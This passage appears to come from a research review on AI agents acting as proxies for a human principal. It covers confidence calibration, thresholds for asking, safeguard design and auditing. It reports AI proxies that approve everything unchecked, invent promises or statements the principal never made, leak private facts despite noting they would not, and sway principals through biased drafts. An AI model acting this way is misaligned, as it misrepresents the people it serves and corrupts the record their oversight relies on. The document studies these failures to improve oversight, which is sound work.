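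Some models do better. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that a model could only guess at, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, about level with a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. Developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones, but a newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367.

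The stated confidence also depends on how the builder asks for it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) kept a set of answers fixed and changed only the wording of the request for confidence. This moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8, the threshold TeaParty uses. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave an answer higher confidence when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when it appeared in the user's message. A builder could therefore show the proxy's draft to the model in a new session, as somebody else's proposal, and ask how likely the lead would be to say it.

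Software can estimate a proxy's confidence from token probabilities instead of asking the proxy to state it. A model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, so if the proxy must answer with a single "yes" or "no", the software can read the probability of each. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared token probabilities with stated confidence in four models answering multiple-choice questions without a reasoning step. The study measured how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% means the confidence doesn't help tell them apart. The results were 62% to 80% for token probabilities, depending on the model and the questions, and 51% to 68% for stated confidence.

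But many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities, and the probabilities are harder to interpret when the proxy writes a sentence. "No, keep it lean" and "Please don't" are both refusals, so each has a lower probability than refusal as a whole. Reasoning can also change what the probabilities mean. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that in one small model, a high probability for the answer was associated with right answers when reasoning was off and wrong answers when it was on. Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better in general. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to measurement, because the method of comparison can change which one does better even when the answers are the same.

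Repeated sampling means asking a proxy the same question several times and treating agreement between its answers as a measure of confidence. This can be badly misleading. When Park and colleagues ran their interview simulations twice, the two runs agreed 96% of the time, but the simulations matched the participants' own answers only 69% of the time. Both runs start from the same interview record and the same model weights, so they fill any gap in the record the same way.

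The same thing happens with factual questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Reasoning seems to make errors more uniform. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off in the same two models, and in all ten comparisons two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning was still worth having because the models made fewer errors, but the remaining errors were easier to mistake for correct answers because they agreed more often.

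Extra computation doesn't make up for missing information about the person either. On a subset of 64 participants, raising Claude Opus 5.5 from medium to maximum effort nearly quadrupled the cost, but the accuracy of the interview simulations stayed at 72.4%. This comparison used a slightly larger set of questions than the main result.

Of these sources, only a track record uses the principal's real decisions. The software counts how often the proxy's predictions have matched the lead's answers for each kind of decision, such as adding a library or approving a plan. If 17 of the last 20 predictions about libraries matched, the software can assign a confidence of 0.85 to the next one. A track record takes time to build, and it gives every library the same confidence, so the proxy resembles Proxy A within that kind of decision.

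A sensible design would rank the questions by the model's stated confidence and use the track record to correct that number. The software could sort past answers into a few bands by stated confidence and report the share of matches in each band instead of the model's number. The 50 to 200 interactions that TeaParty expects would provide enough data for two or three bands per person, but hardly any for separate bands for each kind of decision.

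### The price of asking and the price of a mistake

Once the proxy has a reasonable estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, whether it should answer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. TeaParty's *Research Provenance* traces this approach to a 1999 paper in which the computer scientist Eric Horvitz weighed the expected harm of acting wrongly against that of interrupting the user unnecessarily.

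Let p be the probability that the proxy's answer matches the lead's. If the proxy answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × cost of error. If it asks, the lead gives the right answer by definition, and the only cost is that of asking. The proxy should answer when

(1 − p) × cost of error < cost of asking,

which rearranges to

p > 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of error).

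If a question takes five minutes of the lead's time and a mistake takes 60 minutes to repair, the threshold is 1 − 5/60, or about 0.92. Statisticians derived a rule for classification that is equivalent to the one in *Research Provenance*. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) calls it Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper, and applies it to agents that query medical databases. The rule is optimal only if the probabilities match how often the agents are right, so their confidence is calibrated before the software compares it with the threshold.

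The three imaginary proxies show how many minutes calibration and resolution can save. Each proxy gives the answer to which it assigns the higher probability if that probability is at least 0.92, and otherwise asks the person.

| | Questions to the lead | Wrong answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 100 | 0 | 500 minutes |
| Proxy B | 20 | 4 | 340 minutes |
| Proxy C | 0 | 8 | 480 minutes |

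Proxy A has to ask about everything, so the lead gains nothing from it. Proxy C never asks and saves only 20 minutes. Proxy B saves nearly three hours, and C would save as much after the simple correction described above.

The precedents conflict on the time-zone question, so suppose the proxy puts the chance of a refusal at 0.6. Answering "no" would then lose an expected 24 minutes, while asking would take five, so the proxy should ask. But the lead is on a plane. If the agents have other work, the question can wait until landing with little extra harm. If they have nothing else to do and the delay is as bad as 30 minutes of repair work, the threshold for answering drops to 0.5 and the proxy should answer "no".

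The simple rule also assumes that every mistake is equally bad. Perhaps a wrong approval wastes 20 minutes of the agents' time, because they can easily remove the library, while a wrong refusal wastes 120, because they write conversion code that the lead then throws away. On average, refusing would waste 48 minutes (0.4 × 120) and approving only 12 (0.6 × 20), so it's better to let the agents proceed. The proxy still shouldn't report an approval in the lead's name, because the lead would more likely refuse. It can tell the agents to go ahead provisionally and ask for a decision when the lead lands.

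The agents may also be able to find the answer themselves. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks information and can either search for it or ask a person, which carries a penalty. When the penalty is low, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. When the penalty is higher, it should search first and ask only after a certain number of failures. In the paper's example, the agent asks immediately if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after six if it is 60. The lead's agents could check the project's design notes for a policy on dependencies before they disturb anyone.

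Each question sent to the lead also delays everything behind it in the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of the rule for a busy expert. It counts this delay as part of the burden of asking, so the threshold falls as the queue grows. If the lead lands to a long list and each further question effectively takes 15 minutes once the delay is counted, the threshold drops from 0.92 to 0.75. The proxy then answers some questions it would have sent to the lead on a quiet day, and makes more mistakes as a result.

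TeaParty's fixed threshold of 0.8 implies that a mistake is always five times as bad as a question, whatever the decision is about and however busy the human is. In the lead's case, the ratio is twelve. A better design would set a separate threshold for each kind of decision, such as a high one for deleting a database and a low one for naming a variable.

### Models rarely hold back by themselves

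Builders may not be able to rely on a model to work out when to answer, even if they tell it the penalty for a mistake. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with ten models from 2025. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost a number of points stated in the prompt, and declining scored zero. At a penalty of 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, and telling them explicitly to use their confidence made hardly any difference.

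Wang and colleagues then asked each model for its confidence and applied the threshold themselves, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. This raised every model's score on a very hard exam when penalties were high. GPT-5-mini, for example, went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten models still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. The external rule can't work properly if the models' reported confidence is too high.

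Kumaran's experiment suggests one reason for this. After a model had answered and stated its confidence, a separate prompt showed it the answer and let it either give that answer to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". The stated confidence predicted this choice considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer. The two studies are compatible because a model can tend to answer more often when it is more confident, even if raising the penalty for a mistake barely changes the confidence level below which it declines to answer.

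When a person hasn't settled a question, their proxy needs to treat it differently from one that is merely difficult. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three states of a preference. A preference is established if the person has stated it and nothing contradicts it, uncertain if the evidence is thin or ambiguous, and revised if newer evidence has replaced it. In the paper's example, a user likes savoury food, later mentions exploring bakeries, and finally says they have come to enjoy something sweet.

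The researchers showed people 500 dialogues in five languages and asked which kind of reply from an assistant they preferred.

| Kind of reply | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the old preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check that the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offer options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
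| Adjust to the new evidence | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

People clearly want an assistant to act on an established preference. In the other two states, they don't favour any single response, but very few want the assistant to carry on as before.

Dey and colleagues had eight models reply to simulated users whose preferences changed over many conversations. When the preference was established, 83% of the models' replies took an acceptable approach. That share fell to 37% when the preference was uncertain and 48% when it had been revised. In most of the failures, the model acted on the old preference. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached only 62% when the preference was uncertain and 68% when it had been revised.

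The models recognised a suitable reply much more often than they produced one. Given four replies, two of them acceptable, they picked an acceptable one 82% of the time for uncertain preferences and 84% for revised ones. When told which approach to take, they followed it on 95% of turns. Other changes to the prompt brought no consistent improvement, but training on people's preferences for each state helped. These results suggest that a builder should have the system choose the approach in a separate step and pass that choice to the model that writes the reply. The gate in Xu and colleagues' coding benchmark works in a similar way, deciding whether to rely on a user's history.

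These assistants talked directly to the user, who could answer on the spot. A proxy talks to somebody else, so to "check that the preference still holds", it has to interrupt the principal. The time-zone question is a clear case of an uncertain preference. A good question to the lead would be specific, such as "Does 'keep dependencies few' apply to time zones, or do they fall under 'never write our own'?" The answer would be useful beyond the hour it might save today, because it would also settle later questions. If the lead replies that libraries are fine wherever governments set the rules, that revises the old preference, and the proxy should stop quoting the refusal from three days ago in similar cases.

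### TeaParty's guards

After the model states its confidence, TeaParty's software runs a series of checks rather than relying on the model to be cautious. *Approval Gate and Human Proxy* lists these checks in order. If any check fails, the software caps the confidence at 0.5. That is below the threshold of 0.8, so by default the question goes to the human.

| Guard | Lowers confidence when | On the time-zone question |
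|---|---|---|
| Cold start | The proxy has experience of too few kinds of decision | Off, because the minimum is now zero |
| Contradiction | Retrieved memories conflict and the conflict is unresolved | Depends on how the software classifies the lead's decisions |
| Staleness | Human feedback on this kind of decision is more than 7 days old | Passes, because the lead refused a library 3 days ago |
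| Forced review | A random draw comes up, with a probability of 15% | Sends the question to the lead 15% of the time |
| Track record | After at least 10 cases of this kind, fewer than 85% of predictions matched | Inactive, because there are only three cases |

The guard against contradictions is the most likely to help here, but it works only if the software treats the refusal and the two approvals as an unresolved conflict. If the software instead treats them as a sign that the lead has changed their mind about libraries, the guard does nothing. In that case, 85% of the time, the outcome depends only on the model's own stated confidence.

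Every new project has also been in that position since the developers relaxed the cold-start guard. The guard used to require experience of three kinds of decision before the proxy could answer anything, so every decision point on a new project went to the human, and people started approving things as a formality. According to *Human Proxy*, the developers set the minimum to zero because improved prompts had made the proxy's stated confidence good enough for clear-cut cases. The formal approvals were a real problem, because the deferral rule depends on the lead answering carefully, and a lead who approves everything to clear a queue takes up time without adding information. But the studies of stated confidence give little reason to trust a proxy whose accuracy nobody has measured. A narrower fix would be to ask the human only about the high-stakes decisions on a new project.

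The staleness guard exists because preferences change. It checks whether the human has given feedback on a kind of decision in the last seven days, not the age of the precedent that the proxy relies on, so one recent answer about a library makes a 200-day-old approval usable again. If the lead takes a two-week holiday, every kind of decision goes stale after the first week, and the proxy starts sending all its questions to the lead, who is still away. *Research Provenance* describes the seven-day limit as a simple trigger used in place of a statistical test for drift.

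Forced review deals with a problem in how the proxy learns. The software finds out whether a prediction was right only when the human answers the question, so a proxy that has become overconfident about libraries stops asking about them and never gets the evidence that would correct it. Saketos and colleagues show the same problem in their own setting. TeaParty's solution comes from algorithms for repeated gambles, which keep trying options that look worse in case the first impression was wrong. Proxy B answers 80 of the 100 requests with confidence, so a 15% review would send 12 of those to the lead. These reviews would take 60 minutes and save 36 by preventing mistakes, a net loss of 24 minutes, not counting the value of anything they reveal about the proxy's errors.

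The threefold weighting of corrections lowers the running approval rate but doesn't change the confidence attached to the proxy's next answer, so it is not one of the guards. *Research Provenance* describes a correction as three steps of decay, each of which multiplies the approval rate by 0.7. A single correction would take the rate from 0.9 to 0.31, and it would need six approvals in a row to recover.

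The guards also change the model's confidence score, so the final number is no longer a probability. A score of 0.5 after a forced review may have started as 0.97. Anyone who wants to measure calibration therefore has to store the model's score before the guards change it.

### How much evidence is enough to let it answer

TeaParty's track-record guard starts after ten cases, when a proxy needs at least nine matches to pass. A proxy whose true match rate with the lead is only 70% would pass by luck about 15% of the time, while one with a true rate of 95% would fail about 9% of the time.

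Saketos and colleagues propose a much stricter method. It replaces the observed accuracy with the lowest value still reasonably compatible with the evidence, and compares that value with the threshold. The proxy therefore asks the person more questions when its record is short, and each question lengthens the record. In tests on mathematical and medical questions, with runs of up to 50,000, the method came close to the best possible policy.

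A proxy has far fewer decisions to learn from. Under their formula, ignoring the queue, ten matches out of ten would count as an accuracy of only 0.50 for a proxy that will face 200 decisions. The proxy would need 81 matches in a row to reach the lead's threshold of 0.92. But if a mistake wastes ten minutes instead of 60, the threshold is 0.5 and eleven matches are enough. The lead could therefore delegate low-stakes, reversible decisions fairly soon, and should probably keep answering the high-stakes ones personally throughout the project.

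*Proxy Convergence* is a test that TeaParty's developers have designed for their system but haven't run. One person would work with the same proxy on 50 tasks, then check everything it approved. The developers expect the share of questions that reach the person to fall from 100% to between 20% and 35%, with wrong approvals below 5%. The design needs updating, because it tests an earlier method that calculated confidence from past approval rates. The test may also be too small to confirm that wrong approvals are below 5%. If the proxy approved 50 items and the person agreed with every one, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be almost 6%.

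## How a proxy's errors arise and come to light

Some of the answers a proxy gives without asking the person it represents will be wrong. If the lead's proxy answers 200 questions by itself and 5% of the answers are wrong, the agents will act on ten mistakes as if they were the lead's decisions. How soon anyone notices a mistake depends largely on its cause.

| Error | Example | Who could notice | When |
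|---|---|---|---|
| Generic answer | "UTC everywhere", though the lead stores local times | The lead, or someone comparing many people's proxies | On review |
| Approval of everything | Approves a plan with no way to undo it | The lead, or whoever the failure affects | On review, or when the plan fails |
| Drift | Applies a rule the lead has dropped | The lead | The next time the proxy asks |
| Invented fact or commitment | Promises a client a fix by Friday | The client, then the lead | On Friday |
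| Disclosure | Hints that a client's contract is ending | The lead, if the news gets back | Often never |

The recipient can't spot most of these errors, because it asked the question in order to find out what the lead wanted.

### Generic answers on Habermolt

Generic answers are easiest to see when many proxies answer the same question, because the proxies tend to default to the same reply. This seems to have happened on Habermolt, the public platform where agents debate on behalf of their users.

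A user first chats with their agent, which asks about their values and saves what it learns in a memory file that it uses in every debate. The user also sets how often the agent looks for new debates. Each time it looks, the agent joins any open debate for which it judges the file sufficient, and writes an opinion of two to four sentences in the user's name. The user may not even know that the debate exists. The agent also ranks the statements that agents have proposed as a shared position, and may propose one itself. A voting rule picks the winning statement, and the platform recalculates the result whenever anyone changes a contribution. The user can also send the agent to a particular debate, in which case it first interviews them on that topic.

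A revision page shows users each opinion the agent has submitted for them. They can edit it, ask for a rewrite or withdraw it, and can also change the memory file and the rankings. A weekly email points them to the recent action most likely to misrepresent them, which a language model picks by comparing the agent's actions with the memory file. This check can catch an opinion that contradicts the file, but probably not one that repeats a mistake in the file or a view the user has since given up.

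Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each debate were, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From the memory file, without the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| On a system outside the platform | 0.747 | 107 |
| After interviewing the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one debate, 36 of the 54 autonomous opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents had a memory file that Low and colleagues call substantial, but their minimum for this is 200 characters, or about two sentences. Agents with longer files wrote slightly more typical opinions. Across 772 autonomous opinions, the correlation between file length and similarity to other opinions was +0.15. The agents hosted elsewhere presumably ran on a wider range of models, yet their opinions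 were just as alike, which suggests that the similarity is not caused by the use of one particular model.

Similarity is only indirect evidence of error, because the users may really agree with each other and an unusual opinion can still misrepresent someone. Only 33 opinions followed an interview on the topic, and people who volunteer for an interview may have more distinctive views or pick more divisive debates. The agents' instructions may also explain some of the resemblance, because they require every opinion to open with a clear claim followed by the strongest reason for it. To find out how often the agents were wrong, the platform would have to ask a sample of users for their own opinions before showing them what their agents wrote.

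### What Habermolt's users corrected

Of the 91 users whose Habermolt agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted, but many probably never looked at it.

Low and colleagues also examined 12 exchanges in which users told their agent what it had got wrong. About half followed an email about actions the researchers had picked out as risky, so the exchanges show what users object to but not how common errors are. Some users toned down claims, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a position the agent had left out. One couldn't understand the agent's expert prose and asked for something simpler.

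The overstated claims and missing positions may come from the agents' instructions, which forbid hedging or presenting both sides. The developers wanted to prevent bland, balanced answers, but an agent following these instructions will overstate a user's qualified views.

Nine of the 12 exchanges ended with the user saving a new version. In one of the other three, the user objected that central planning had failed in the USSR. The agent accepted the point in its rewrite but still argued for world government, and the user gave up.

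A successful correction usually updates the memory file too, but it leaves the agent's earlier opinions in similar debates unchanged. The user has to find and fix each one, so a mistake in the file creates more work when the agent is more active. The engineering lead would have the same problem. Deleting "keep dependencies few" from the record would change the proxy's next answer, but the agents would already have written code to comply with its earlier answers. The lead could find that code only if the software had stored which entries each answer relied on.

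The platform also can't distinguish a user who is correcting the agent from one who has changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking the user which it is, because only a correction shows that the agent misrepresented them.

### Too much agreement, and too much correctness

A proxy that approves everything can go unnoticed for longer, because people who get the answer they wanted rarely question it. *Human Proxy* calls the result the illusion of review, in which bad work goes through because it met no objection.

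In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) measured a similar tendency using real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. A model received a customer's demographic details and the conversation so far, and wrote the customer's next message. Among customers who didn't buy, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The simulated customers kept considering the offer when the real ones were losing interest, though they didn't invent purchases.

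Telling the model that it could be bored or impatient reduced its average bias to about a fifth, but mostly by making the eventual buyers too reluctant. A builder who tells a proxy to be more critical may likewise get a realistic number of refusals, but on the wrong questions. A proxy with a good record of the person should do better, though, because Chen's model had no record of the individual customers.

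Some newer models object too often. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) had models write the user's next message in real chats where the assistant had just challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A GPT-6 model called Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its reaction depended much more on whether the assistant was right. Luna objected to 16% of the assistant's endorsements when the user's belief was correct and 58% when it was mistaken.

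In one chat, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The user then repeated the argument, but Luna, writing as the user, explained what was wrong with it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as much as real users did, but pushed back at least twice as often.

A model that corrects the person it represents is a poor proxy, though it may be a useful reviewer. The digital twins that gave textbook answers where people made mistakes had the same fault. Huang used language models to judge both the objections and the beliefs, and the models playing users were given only the conversation, so the figures could be quite different for a proxy with a full record.

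### Outdated preferences and invented facts

Most preferences are fairly stable. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tracked 1,554 interests of its benchmark personas over time and found that 77% were reinforced by repeated engagement, while 8% were newly emerging. An audit of a proxy's answers will therefore mostly sample preferences that haven't changed, and may miss the few that have.

An outdated preference can also affect an answer that looks mostly right. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a user asks for resources on the theory of Indian classical music. The agent recommends suitable ones but connects them to the user's old interest in Pacific Island texts and rhythms. Similarly, the lead's proxy might approve a library, as the lead now would, but add a condition the lead dropped months ago.

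The type of memory affects how well a proxy keeps up with changing preferences. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) traces a user whose tastes in food change over 20 tasks. A system that kept rewriting a summary crossed out spicy food and pork when the user gave them up. A system that retrieved old records often failed to find the current preferences, even though it had stored them, and its total score was 0.18 lower. This is only one user, but it is a reason to combine retrieval with a summary that the software keeps up to date.

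Models also invent things their principals never said. After a challenge, about a fifth of Luna's messages claimed that the assistant had misread the request, with phrases such as "I meant". Huang had another model examine 40 of these messages. In 19, Luna had reinterpreted the request, often by referring to something the user had never mentioned.

A proxy can invent a promise in the same way it can invent what a user meant. If a client asks when a fix will be ready, the lead's proxy may say "Friday" because an engineering lead might plausibly say that. The client has no reason to doubt it, and the lead may not find out until the client asks where the fix is. Whether the company has to honour the date is a legal question. Software can prevent many of these errors by blocking any date, price or promise that doesn't appear in the record, which is easier than checking whether the proxy has guessed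 a preference correctly.

### Private information

Disclosure differs from the other errors because the proxy's decision may be exactly the one the principal would have made. Suppose the lead's messages show that the company is about to drop a client, and the agents ask whether to finish a feature for that client. The proxy replies, "Don't bother." The lead would have made the same decision but worded it more vaguely, because anyone who reads that reply in the agents' log can guess the news.

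*AgentTell* (2026) studied how agents that browse the web give away secrets through their choices. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share a certain fact. In 784 of these sessions (57%), it revealed the fact anyway. One agent noted that it would continue without telling a new site which subscription the user had, then opened the guide for that subscription.

Agents could avoid this by choosing a general help page instead. In 840 sessions, an agent that had recorded the secret in its notes later chose the general page, and in 839 of them its reasoning when choosing cited the privacy instruction. An earlier note therefore seems to offer little protection unless the agent considers it again at each choice.

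Sharing one memory between different audiences creates another risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes this as moving information out of the context in which it was appropriate, and mentions a startup whose agent accidentally disclosed confidential information in 2025 about a possible acquisition. In *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), an agent called Liv takes part in a group chat with the person who built it. If Liv saves something from a private conversation with its builder to a file, and the software loads that file in a group session, the whole group may learn about it. The others can't tell whether the builder asked for a particular reply, so they may mistake a leak for something the builder wanted to share.

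The lead's proxy may be especially likely to leak personal data because its recipients are software. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) reports that language models leak more of it to other agents than to humans.

A proxy can also withhold too much. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AI Delegates with a Dual Focus*, point out that people often have to reveal something personal to get what they want, such as when asking for a recommendation letter or getting to know someone. In their initial survey of 70 people, which covered 12 everyday tasks and 20 kinds of relationship, participants were least willing to use an AI delegate in intimate relationships and more willing in social and professional ones.

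Zhang and colleagues' delegate divides the work between four agents. One assesses the situation and the relationship, another decides how much to disclose and when, a third retrieves only the private details that this plan requires, and the last writes the reply. The agent that writes the reply therefore never has access to all the private information. Zhang and colleagues report that the system protected privacy while still disclosing details that served the user's goals, but they tested it in conversations between invented people, and language models did much of the scoring.

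Limiting a proxy's access in this way is better than relying on its discretion, because nobody can take back a disclosure. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people who notice an agent sharing information inappropriately trust agents less and become more cautious about letting them handle personal information. But many principals will never find out about a disclosure, because the recipient doesn't know the information was private and so has no reason to mention it.

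### Four ways to find errors

The most reliable check is a blind comparison, in which the lead answers the same question without seeing the proxy's reply. This can reveal generic answers, excessive approval and drift, but not disclosures, because a reply such as "Don't bother" would count as a match even if it was unsuitable for the person who received it. To catch disclosures, the lead has to read the proxy's words afterwards and judge whether they suited that recipient.

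Answering every question again would defeat the purpose of having a proxy, so in practice the lead would check a random sample. Suppose the proxy has given 200 answers by itself, 5% are wrong, and the lead reviews 15%, the same share as in TeaParty's forced reviews. That makes 30 reviews. Each has a 95% chance of showing a correct answer, so the chance that all 30 do is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21.

About one audit in five will therefore find nothing, even though roughly ten of the 200 answers are wrong. On average, an audit will find 1.5 of them. As with TeaParty's planned 50-task test, a clean result would prove little, since the true error rate could still be as high as about 9.5%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the lead would have to review 59 answers, or nearly a third.

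A targeted audit can find more errors for the same effort. The lead might review answers that would be hard to reverse, or those that the proxy also gives when it has no record. But these answers aren't typical, so their error rate doesn't show the proxy's overall accuracy. A sensible audit would divide its reviews between a random sample, to measure accuracy, and risky answers, to find errors.

Complaints from recipients take the lead no effort to collect, but they mostly concern wrong refusals, because agents that can't use a library may object and explain why they need it, while agents that get permission carry on. A lead who relies on complaints might therefore make the proxy more lenient when it already approves too much.

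Reversals are informative too, but they come late and can be ambiguous. If the lead removes a library a month after the proxy approved it, the proxy may have been wrong, or the lead may have changed their mind, or the library may have got worse. A lack of reversal is even harder to interpret, because once the agents have built a lot of code around a library, the lead may keep it just to avoid the work of replacing it.

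### Why a principal may let a wrong answer stand

The audit calculation assumes that the lead recognises every error on review. The lead is more likely to do so in a blind comparison than when reading the proxy's answer and deciding whether to approve it. In experiments on choice blindness, people appear not to notice that someone has switched their choice, which suggests that they can accept answers they never gave.

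In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people in a park filled in a questionnaire about moral questions. A hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of some statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to agree that this should be permitted. The researchers asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the slip had reversed.

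Participants corrected, or later claimed to have found suspicious, about half of the reversed answers, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Many argued coherently for the opposite of their original position. People with stronger views on a statement were more likely to notice a reversal, but even when their ratings were at the ends of the scale, people missed about a third of the reversals. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), people detected at most 22% of the changes to their answers on political issues during a Swedish election campaign.

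In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written text. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and chose the better one. On some trials, the next page showed the response they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. They noticed only 9% of these swaps.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues doubt that people are so unaware of their choices. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), they had 41 people choose between photographs and sometimes showed them the wrong one. Participants pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time, and 92% including those they identified afterwards. Their pupils also widened at swaps they didn't mention. Ten people never objected during the experiment, but nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of it. In a second experiment with black-and-white faces, participants reported 72%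 of swaps at the time or later, so some swaps probably went unnoticed.

Under either explanation, someone auditing a proxy can't treat a lead's silence as approval. The lead may miss an error, or may notice it and assume there was a good reason. If a lead objected to only half of the errors they reviewed, the chance that the 30 reviews would produce no objections would rise from 21% to 47%. At Wu's detection rate of 9%, it would be 87%.

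These experiments tricked people about their own past choices, whereas the lead knows that a proxy wrote the answer. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the lead's situation. In its main experiment, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues. An AI model then wrote another version based on the person's rating, bullet points or paragraph, and the researchers asked the person to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

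People edited the AI version only 23% of the time, usually lightly, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. But readers who didn't know which version was which rated the AI-assisted writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and the writers themselves 7.8 points more confident. AI-assisted writers also seemed more alike. Most of the writers had said they didn't want AI to make their views look more extreme. Warning them that it tended to do so had no reliable effect on how often they edited or preferred the AI text.

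Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration either. Having it write several versions and choosing the one closest to the writer's predicted position cut the exaggeration by more than half, but people then preferred the AI text less often (49% of the time, down from 59%). They apparently liked the confident tone that came with the exaggeration. A proxy's builder should therefore not treat a principal's satisfaction with an answer as proof that it is accurate. However, the study used models from 2025, and people might edit more carefully when they have something at stake.

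### How an influenced answer enters the record

Reviewing a proxy's answers can also change what the principal thinks. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey.

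*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* confirmed the effect with 2,582 people and on other topics, such as the death penalty. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, those who used the biased assistant moved almost half a point on a five-point scale towards its position. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. About three quarters of the assistant's users called it reasonable and balanced, and warning people before or after they used it didn't reduce the shift.

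*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers the explanation that people who wrote with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. All these studies used deliberately biased assistants, so an ordinary proxy would probably have a weaker effect. But its draft still directs the principal's attention to some considerations and away from others.

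Suppose the proxy drafts a refusal of the time zone library, with the reason "Keep dependencies few." Without the draft, the lead would have written, "Use a library wherever governments set the rules." Instead, the lead reads the draft, thinks about the number of dependencies, and changes the answer to "Fine, but only this one." This looks like a successful correction because it permits the library. But the software now stores a narrow exception in the lead's own words and has no record of the rule about governments. When the agents later ask about a library for tax rates, the proxy will probably refuse it.

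The principal may not correct the mistake later, because an altered answer can replace the original in memory. When participants in *Self-delivered misinformation* missed a change to one of their answers, their later recollection of the original had shifted toward the change in 68% of cases. For unaltered answers, only 19% of recollections differed from the original. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback about their survey answers could also make people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least for a while.

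According to *Human Proxy*, corrections the human makes in ordinary conversation with TeaParty go into the same memory that the proxy uses for its decisions. An answer influenced by the proxy's draft can therefore affect every similar decision that follows. It also raises the proxy's measured accuracy. If a proxy would match the lead's independent answers on 80 of 100 questions, but the lead sees the drafts first and lets half of the 20 wrong ones stand, the software will record 90 matches. The proxy will seem to have earned more autonomy, and the record will contain ten answers that the lead would not have given.

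Wu's experiments with reward models, which learn from human choices to score AI responses, show how hard such contamination can be to detect. When Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 10% of the training examples, accuracy on the standard test fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping them in the 30% of examples where the two responses were hardest to tell apart nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while swapping them in the easiest 30% did little damage. A proxy's record is much smaller and works differently, but the questions it refers to its principal are also mostly close calls, where a draft is most likely to influence the answer.

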